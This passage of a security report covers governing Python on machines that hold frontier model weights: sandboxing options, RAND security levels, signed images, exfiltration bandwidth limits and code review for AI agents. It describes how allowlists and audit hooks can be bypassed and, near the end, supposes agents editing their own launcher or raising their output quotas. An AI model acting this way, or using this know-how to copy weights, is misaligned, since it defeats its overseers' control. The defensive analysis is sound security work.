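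The generated Python files could also bypass the open-code hook. In *[Bug] torch.compile() failing*, a Windows user reported that PyTorch couldn't import a file it had just written to the user's temporary folder. PyTorch had tried to decode the file with a Windows character set, but Python's import system normally assumes UTF-8. This suggests that PyTorch opened the file as ordinary text and then compiled it. If so, the hook would never receive the file, and an administrator would have to rely on the `compile` and `exec` audit events.

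Moving the files to a folder that allows execution would keep PyTorch working but give users a place where they can both write and execute files. Turning off the saved copies wouldn't help, because PyTorch would compile the code again. NVIDIA's TensorRT-RTX, which runs trained models, has settings that forbid executable temporary files, but NVIDIA's *Runtime* warns that some ways of loading its components then stop working.

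### Compiling the code in advance

An organization that runs a finished model can avoid much of this by compiling on one machine and copying the results to others. *Enabling cache for torch.compile* describes how to do this with SGLang, a program that serves language models. Software for Amazon's AI chips has a setting that treats missing compiled code as a fatal error, and AWS recommends this setting when everything must be compiled beforehand. The machine that serves the model then has a fixed set of files, which an administrator can approve.

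The files still need protection. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* tells organizations that share machines between customers to compile models on a trusted machine and sign them before transferring them. PyTorch checks that saved code matches the GPU type and the installed versions of PyTorch and Triton, but this doesn't check who created the code. According to Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026), Triton loads a matching kernel without checking whether anyone has changed it. Red Hat considers it unclear whether an attacker could use this to take control, but says a changed kernel could cause crashes or corrupt results.

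Red Hat's solution is an extension that checks a signature before Triton loads a saved kernel. In a demonstration, staff overwrote part of a signed kernel with random data, and Triton stopped with the error "Invalid signature". The extension has several limitations:

- It can't sign kernels as Triton compiles them, so someone has to test them, copy them to another folder and sign them there.
- It doesn't cover the shared libraries that connect Triton to the GPU driver, although these run on the main processor with the same access as any other native code.
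- It checks the files before a different part of Triton loads them, so an attacker who can write to the folder may be able to change them in between.
- PyTorch and vLLM, another program for serving language models, keep their own copies of compiled kernels and load them without the check after the first use.

These problems look solvable for a model that changes once a month, but they are much harder for researchers who change their code several times an hour, since each change may produce new kernels.

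### RestrictedPython

When Tav proposed the change to Python in 2009, another developer asked why Tav didn't just use RestrictedPython, a package from the Zope web framework. Tav wanted something faster and simpler.

RestrictedPython rewrites a script before Python compiles it, so that operations such as reading an object's attributes go through checks that the host application supplies. The application also decides which functions and modules the script can use. This suits short scripts that customize an application. If the application allowed a script to import PyTorch, the checks would cover the script but not PyTorch's own code, which could still read files and compile kernels.

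RestrictedPython has lasted longer than rexec and pysandbox, but its maintainers have fixed security flaws in it several times. It runs inside standard Python, so it depends on the same large interpreter that Stinner gave up trying to secure. It is safest as an extra layer inside an isolated process.

### Small interpreters for AI agents

A newer approach is to write a separate interpreter that supports only part of Python. Pydantic, which makes Python development tools, created one called Monty for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent can often work faster by writing a short program than by requesting one tool at a time, but standard Python would give that program far more access than it needs.

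Monty doesn't use any of standard Python's code. A script starts with no access to files, the network or environment variables, and can reach them only through functions and folders that the host application provides. In Pydantic's example, an agent compares the weather in London and Paris using three functions, which get a city's coordinates, the temperature and a description. The agent's script can loop over cities and combine the results, but it can reach the internet only through those functions.

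This is close to the arrangement that makes Constrained Language Mode workable, where approved functions carry out the tasks and code in the restricted language calls them and combines their results. On a machine used for AI research, one function might start an approved training job and another might return its test score. An agent could then try ten settings and compare the scores without being able to read the weights. But if someone added a function that opened any file by name, the restriction would lose most of its value, just as a PowerShell module can undo Constrained Language Mode by exporting a powerful helper function.

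Monty can't run machine learning code itself. It has no interface for calling native libraries, and Pydantic says it will probably never support third-party packages, which rules out PyTorch. Its first versions didn't support classes either.

Its security record is encouraging but short. Pydantic says that people have tried hard to break out and that it knows of no one who has succeeded, but also that "real hardness comes with time and stress". For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had an AI coding agent review the project and found that unsupported features generally produced errors instead of giving scripts access to the host. This is useful evidence, but a review by security specialists would be stronger. *monty*, the documentation for version 0.0.21, still calls the project experimental and "not ready for prime time".

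Monty can run inside the host application's process, where it starts in a few microseconds, but a serious flaw in Monty could then expose everything in that process. The project also offers separate worker processes, which seem a better choice near anything valuable.

### Isolation by the operating system

An operating system can restrict a whole Python process without changing the language. This avoids the problem PEP 578 describes, because the interpreter can keep its dangerous functions while the system limits what they can access.

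Microsoft's *Sandboxing Python with Win32 App Isolation* (2024) demonstrated this with unmodified Python 3.12.2. Win32 App Isolation is a Windows feature that separates an ordinary desktop program from the rest of the system. Python had no network access, and the user had to give permission before it could open a file, including the script it was about to run. Windows also blocked file access when the script called a Windows function directly or started another program, whereas an audit hook would depend on Python to report those calls.

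On a server, nobody is there to answer the prompts, but an administrator can leave them out. Windows then denies access to any user file that the administrator hasn't made available. Microsoft's tests didn't include PyTorch or a GPU, so they don't show whether machine learning code would work. They also didn't include attempts to break the isolation. The feature needed a preview build of Windows at the time, and it isn't available on Linux.

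Linux can limit which requests a process makes to the kernel. In the forum thread *Locking down embedded interpreter for security*, a developer described a program that loaded all the files it needed and then gave up permission to open more. This worked for plugins written in C, but Python plugins may import modules later, which requires opening more files. `torch.compile` would cause the same problem, because it writes files and calls compilers long after a program starts. Christian Heimes considered this kind of isolation the most secure approach in the thread, but called it "painful and tedious to implement".

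The sandbox described by PyPy, an alternative version of Python, goes further. The untrusted process can't perform any input or output itself, so it sends each request to a trusted process, which decides whether to carry it out. This would be a poor fit for PyTorch, because PyTorch's native libraries communicate directly with the GPU driver.

Containers and virtual machines are the practical options for machine learning. Both can run standard Python with PyTorch, native extensions and newly compiled GPU kernels if the administrator gives them access to a GPU. A container shares the host's operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which usually gives stronger separation but takes more work and memory. Pydantic measured a startup time of 195 milliseconds for a container, a delay that matters for an agent running thousands of tiny scripts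 but not for a week-long training job.

Tighter settings can still cause problems. On OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, some GPU containers failed when administrators made the containers' main file system read-only. Red Hat's *GPU workloads with readOnlyRootFilesystem=true fail to run, show NVIDIA hook errors* explains that NVIDIA's setup steps needed to write to it. Red Hat fixed this by running those steps before making the file system read-only.

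Isolation limits what a process can reach, but not which scripts it runs. If a container can read the weights and write to a shared disk, any script inside it can copy the weights to that disk. A training job needs to read the weights, so the administrator has to concentrate on limiting where the job can write or send data.

### Where a restricted Python is realistic

A restricted Python is realistic when an administrator can list every function a script needs, and the list is short and stable. Examples include an AI agent searching logs, a researcher submitting approved training jobs with different settings, formulas in reports, and small customizations to an application. These scripts mostly call operations that someone has already reviewed, so they have little need for native libraries or a way to compile code.

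A constrained mode isn't realistic for training models, writing GPU kernels, debugging PyTorch or exploring data in an interactive session. This work needs the full language and large libraries, and researchers can't predict which functions they will use next. Isolation can limit the damage code does, but the isolated code still has to run in standard Python.

Serving a finished model also usually requires standard Python, but the code changes less often. An organization can approve a fixed set of scripts and libraries, compile the kernels in advance, and set the server not to start if any kernel is missing. It then gets much of the control it would want from a restricted language without having to rewrite the serving software.

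## How should Python be governed on hosts that hold frontier model weights?

The main published guidance on protecting model weights recommends that organizations run only approved software on machines that can reach the weights. It doesn't explain how to treat an approved Python interpreter, which will run the weight-copying script from earlier sections just as it runs a training job. Organizations therefore have to work out their own rule for Python. Experience with script control in Windows helps, but the right rule depends mostly on how often the machine's code changes.

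### What the published guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance comes from RAND, a US research organization. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, each of which includes the measures from the levels before it. RAND calls the levels rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
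|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Limit access to the weights and log it |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers only, and record each use of code that can access them |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Allow access only through approved interfaces, and have two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Run only allowlisted applications, and limit outgoing data in hardware |
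| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on an isolated network or in specialized hardware |

At RAND's security level 3, even authorized users can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Instead, they can call functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code in an environment that limits its output, or work freely on an isolated network in a guarded room. Code that accesses the weights should use "the minimal amount of (highly trusted and well-established) external code necessary". RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, fail these requirements because they give full access to the weights.

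Level 4 adds application control: "Only trusted applications are allowed to execute on devices with access." An application needs a thorough security review before it can run, unless there is an important business need for it. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. A laboratory that can't work without PyTorch would presumably use the exception, so the rule might do little to restrict the software that handles the weights most.

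RAND's detailed measures for levels 1 to 4 don't mention interpreters, so an administrator could claim to meet the level 4 rule by approving Python alone. The weight-copying script would still run unless the administrator also required approval for each Python file.

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the levels to the techniques behind AI models and comes closer to a rule for Python. It recommends reviewing each software dependency, adding it to an allowlist and fixing its version. It cites an attack in which hackers replaced a component of a PyTorch test release with a malicious package and extracted sensitive data. However, its specific rules for scripts cover Office macros and JavaScript in web browsers, not Python. The six controls for deployed weights in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* all concern access,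 storage or encryption, not which code may run.

In 2025, Anthropic adopted a security standard called ASL-3 when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. The standard includes measures "to ensure only trusted code and hardware is used". Anthropic's report on the standard describes using an allowlist of programs to protect employees' devices, where it "blocks execution of less sophisticated malware". The report's description of the security measures doesn't mention an allowlist on the servers that hold weights, or any rule for interpreters.

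ASL-3 also excludes threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights, though it covers threats from ordinary employees. These insiders are among the people best placed to misuse Python. The user in the running example is probably one of them, since their account can read the weights file.

Anthropic's current goals are broader and include a large set of security improvements by July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). By January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems. It still applies ASL-3 protections to its most capable models. The public version of these goals doesn't mention Python, but it omits details that could help attackers, so Anthropic may have a rule that it hasn't published.

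### Approving code before it reaches the machine

Standard Python doesn't check whether anyone has approved a script, but an organization can approve a whole package of software before any machine runs it. Google and Apple have described large systems that work this way.

Google uses a system called Binary Authorization for Borg to check jobs before they start in its data centers. It can require a job's software to come from reviewed source code and a trusted build system. Each service has its own policy, which can begin by only recording violations, much like audit mode on Windows. Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but this leaves a record for others to examine.

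Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Its servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they can't create new executable code while running. Apple also left out remote shells, which administrators use to type commands on a server. Apple publishes a record of each software release, and a user's device sends data to a server only after verifying that it runs a published release.

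The important difference for Python is that Apple's servers keep enforcing the rule after the software starts. A check made only before launch can cover every Python file in a job's package, but not a script that the job downloads an hour later. Enforcing it at that stage is much easier for Apple, which designs the chips, the operating system and the AI software. A laboratory that uses PyTorch would have to compile all its GPU code in advance to follow the same rule.

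### A policy for each kind of host

Inference servers, training clusters and research machines need different rules. An inference server runs a finished model for users, a training cluster runs jobs that someone has reviewed, and a research machine is where people or AI agents write new code.

| Measure | Inference server | Training cluster | Research machine | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only approved Python files | Yes | Yes, for each job | No | Inference from Windows script enforcement; RAND asks only for approved applications |
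| Refuse typed code | Yes | Yes | No | Linux guidance for system services; its use here is an inference |
| Use audit hooks | Log events and block a few | Log events and block a few | Log events | Inference from Dower's advice on Python |
| Isolate Python | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the strictest limit on output | RAND |
| Remove other interpreters | Yes | Yes | No | Inference from Microsoft's block list |

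None of the three policies removes Python. Removing it would be the simplest solution for a machine that only stores weights, such as a backup server, since storing and encrypting files doesn't require Python.

### The inference server

An inference server runs the same program until the next release, so approval costs less here than on the other machines.

The laboratory would put Python, its libraries, the serving program and the compiled GPU code into one signed image, which the server would treat as read-only. Similarly, RAND's level 3 asks the organization to keep a "gold image", a protected copy of all software relevant to the weights' security, and to compare it frequently with the software in use. The comparison would reveal a new script on the disk, but not code that someone typed into Python.

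Python therefore also has to block code from outside the image. The Linux kernel documentation gives Python on a server as an example of an interpreter that should check scripts with the kernel, because those scripts can make any request to the kernel and access arbitrary files. It contrasts this with JavaScript in a web browser, which should already be sandboxed. Since no released version of Python appears to make the check, the laboratory would need a custom launcher like Dower's spython. Its open-code hook would allow only files from the signed image, and the launcher would not run typed commands.

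The image should leave out ordinary Python, Perl, compilers and package installers, because an attacker could use any of them to get around the launcher. It should also leave out shells such as Bash, which are interpreters too. Many servers use shell scripts to start their software, so developers would have to move those steps into the launcher.

Code that Python creates from text is harder to control, because ordinary libraries create it too. For example, Python's dataclasses module, which programmers use to define simple records, writes short functions as text and then executes them. An audit hook that ended the process whenever this happened would probably stop the server from starting. A more practical hook could log this code while the server loads and block it once the server is ready for requests. Developers would have to test this, because some libraries load parts of themselves only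 when a program first needs them.

These rules would stop engineers from opening a Python prompt on a live server, editing a file there to fix an urgent bug or attaching Python's new debugger. Engineers would have to reproduce the problem on a test machine, preferably with a small model whose weights aren't valuable, and then release a new image. Some faults appear only under real traffic, so the laboratory would need an emergency procedure. It could require two people to approve temporary access, as Anthropic already does for employees who need access to weights.

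### The training cluster

A training cluster runs many different programs, but it doesn't need to accept code directly from researchers. For example, a researcher who wants to change how quickly a model learns submits the change, and a colleague reads and approves it. A build system then packages the approved code with fixed versions of its libraries and signs the package. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, starts only signed packages.

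This follows RAND's rule that at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. On the training machines, the custom launcher would enforce the rule by blocking Python files from outside the package.

The approval also has to cover the job's settings. If an approved training script lets users choose where to save the model, a thief could leave the code unchanged and choose a folder that another system copies outside the cluster. The signed PowerShell scripts that ran unapproved input had the same weakness. The scheduler should choose the destination from a fixed list. The job should also refuse saved Python objects that refer to unexpected functions, since loading them can run code.

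Generated GPU code needs an exception because `torch.compile` has to write files and load them as code. Each job therefore needs at least one folder where it can do both. The cluster could give every job its own folder and erase it when the job ends. Malicious code in the job could still put a library there and load it, so the cluster also needs isolation and limits on outgoing data.

At level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. This gives more people a chance to notice a malicious change. It also prevents an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. The delay would make sense for the launcher, the scheduler and the program that saves models. Applying it to every experiment would slow research much more, and RAND doesn't ask for that.

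Researchers could no longer log in to a training machine and repair a job by hand. If a job failed at night, expensive GPUs could sit idle until a second person approved a fix. The laboratory could reduce these delays by approving some responses in advance, such as restarting from the last saved copy or choosing a learning rate within a stated range. A fix for a new bug would still need a second person's approval.

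### The research machine

Approving each file would stop the work on a research machine, because researchers type a few lines, look at the result and type a few more. PowerShell could allow this interactive work in Constrained Language Mode, but Python has no equivalent that can run PyTorch. The practical choice is to let Python run freely and control its access to the weights.

RAND's preferred interfaces for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) show how this could work. The weights stay on another machine, which offers two functions. One runs inputs through the model and returns its final layer's output. The other calculates how a change in the inputs would affect that output. A researcher can write any Python code that calls these functions without getting a copy of the weights.

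Someone still has to review the functions carefully. RAND warns that a function returning one chosen weight looks harmless, but a script could call it repeatedly until it had all the weights. Letting researchers define their own measure of the model's error creates a similar risk, because they could choose a measure that reveals the weights.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, need more access because they often have to examine its internal calculations. RAND would let them run arbitrary code next to the weights if the environment strictly limited what came out, and suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. If one internal state of the model consisted of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, the quota would cover 50,000 states a month. A large study could produce far more, so the researcher would have to analyze the data inside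 the environment and take out only the results.

For the most flexible work, RAND suggests an isolated network in a room that electronic devices can't enter or leave. It would limit this direct access to 50 people, compared with 100 for the environment with limited output. Experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some said weights couldn't be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

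Audit hooks are useful mainly for logging on a research machine, because researchers need to run native code, which can bypass the hooks.

With AI agents, code runs on the research machine, but the model that writes it may run elsewhere. If so, every command's output becomes outgoing data, because the model uses it to choose the next command. For level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend banning coding assistants that communicate with outside companies from work on sensitive techniques. For weights, a laboratory could run the agent's model inside the protected environment or count its traffic toward the quota.

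Researchers would no longer be able to install a package from the internet whenever they wanted, or copy a model to a more convenient machine. The laboratory could provide a local collection of reviewed packages and, for other experiments, separate machines that hold no valuable weights.

### Approved code can copy the weights

The most serious objection to requiring approval for Python files is that some approved code has to read the weights. A serving program loads them into memory, and a training program saves new copies. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of these programs, or an employee who misuses one, could take the weights without running an unapproved script. Microsoft's promise to fix flaws in App Control excludes bypasses through permitted applications for much the same reason.

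Approval still helps, because an attacker can't just write a new program and run it. The attacker has to find a useful flaw in existing code or get a malicious change past a reviewer. But approval can't be the only protection, especially against someone who helps write the approved code.

A stronger approach is to separate the code that reads the weights from other code. It needs to run in its own process or on its own machine, because Python can't reliably protect the weights from other code in the same process. A separate service can accept and return text without giving the caller any way to read its memory. If that service uses Python, it should follow the strict policy for an inference server.

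Confidential computing could strengthen this arrangement. It uses a protected area of the hardware to keep data secret even from the machine's administrators. Under RAND's design, the key to the weights exists only inside this area, which runs only "prespecified and audited signed code". That code must be unable to output the weights or the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the approach, but in 2024 RAND said the GPU versions might not be ready for production and lacked protection against physical attacks.

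Python could weaken this protection too. The hardware can prove which program it loaded, but if that program is an interpreter, the proof doesn't cover scripts the interpreter reads later. The approved software would have to include every Python file it needs and refuse to run any others. RAND doesn't discuss this case, but the weakness follows from how interpreters work.

### How much time a traffic limit buys

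Model weights are very large, so limiting outgoing data can slow a theft even when all other controls have failed. Anthropic describes its limits on outgoing traffic as more specific to protecting weights than its other controls, many of which follow practices used elsewhere. In 2025 it called the limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until it would be very hard to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

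A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

An attacker may not need the whole file. RAND advises organizations to assume that an attacker will store each weight in only four bits, which often preserves decent performance and would reduce this model to 500 gigabytes. Stealing only part of a model may also be dangerous, so RAND suggests assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory.

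| Amount the thief needs | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 25 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes, the full model | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| 500 gigabytes, at four bits per weight | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| 200 gigabytes, a tenth of the full size | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 2 years |

The slowest speed is close to RAND's example for level 4, which limits total output to 5% of the weights' size per year. A constant 10 megabits per second would let out about 20 full copies a year. A limit of 10 megabits per second is therefore useful only if someone notices the theft and stops it within days. A patient thief could also hide among normal traffic by using a small part of the connection, so the organization should limit the total amount of data sent out as well as the speed.

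The limit must apply to all the exits together. If ten servers could each send 10 megabits per second, a thief controlling all ten could take the full model in less than two days. Quotas for individual researchers have the same problem. At 1 gigabyte a month, one researcher would need almost 42 years to take the four-bit version, but 50 researchers working together, or an attacker with all their accounts, would need 10 months. RAND's suggested quota therefore depends on monitoring the accounts as a group.

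A low traffic limit can interfere with normal service. If a token, the unit of text that a language model produces, takes up about 4.5 bytes, 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 280,000 tokens a second, and 25 kilobits per second is enough for about 700. The lower rate might be enough for a small internal service, but not for a data center with millions of users. This may help explain why some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

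The traffic limit should be outside the machine that runs Python, because code that took control of the machine could otherwise remove it. At level 4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. Legitimate copies, such as those for a new data center, need a separate process in which several people, including a senior executive, approve each one. The hosts also need physical security, because a traffic limit doesn't stop a thief from carrying away a disk.

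### Review and isolation slow research

RAND accepts that its higher security levels reduce productivity, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would cost the most. Researchers often learn by trying many small ideas, most of which fail. If each attempt had to wait an hour for approval, a researcher might manage only a few a day and would skip some ideas as not worth the wait.

Anthropic has tried to measure part of this burden. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to build a small-scale version of its main work under extreme security, including isolated networks with limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test the effect on productivity. It hasn't published the results. It plans to run inference systems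 in isolated environments soon, but it gave less attention to the corresponding physical security.

Anthropic's decision to start with inference makes sense because serving code changes least often. A laboratory could apply the strict Python policy to inference servers first and then to reviewed training jobs, while leaving new research code unrestricted in an isolated environment.

An audit period would help the laboratory estimate how much work enforcement would disrupt before it begins. A custom Python launcher could log unapproved files but still run them, and the laboratory could then count the jobs that would have failed and the people who would have had to wait.

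Exceptions would probably accumulate, as they do on Windows. Anthropic lists reducing exceptions to its controls among its planned improvements. Each exception for Python should have an expiry date, because one unrestricted interpreter could be enough to bypass the policy on that machine.

### AI agents write code faster than people can approve it

It becomes harder for people to approve code when AI agents write it. Suppose an agent changes a script every five minutes during an eight-hour day, producing 96 versions. If a careful review of each took 15 minutes, one agent would keep three full-time reviewers busy. Requiring a second reviewer would double the work, and a laboratory might run hundreds of agents.

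Anthropic said in 2026 that people increasingly rely on its models to write high-stakes code. It thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. A policy that requires a person to read every script may therefore fail soon, either because research stops or because reviewers approve code they haven't read.

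AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files and when a developer makes a minor update to an approved change. This is reasonable because a mistake there is less likely to expose the weights. AI review is a weaker safeguard for the launcher or the service that holds the weights. Two copies of the same model may miss the same flaw, and an attacker who can mislead one can probably mislead the other. For the most sensitive code, an AI reviewer should add to the two people that RAND requires, not replace one.

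A better solution is to reduce the number of scripts that need approval. An agent could run all 96 versions in an isolated environment with no direct access to the weights and a strict limit on output. Nobody would have to approve the 95 it discarded. If the remaining version was worth running on the training cluster, two people would review it, along with its settings and any new libraries.

Agents that only need to try different settings could start reviewed training jobs through a small restricted interpreter like Monty, without creating any code for the cluster to approve. This wouldn't work for an agent inventing a new training method, because the new method would itself be code.

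The laboratory must also prevent agents from changing their own limits. An agent that can edit the launcher, approve a package or raise its output quota could remove the protection without breaking any rule. These permissions should belong to separate accounts that agents can't use, and every change to them should require human approval, however quickly the rest of the code changes.
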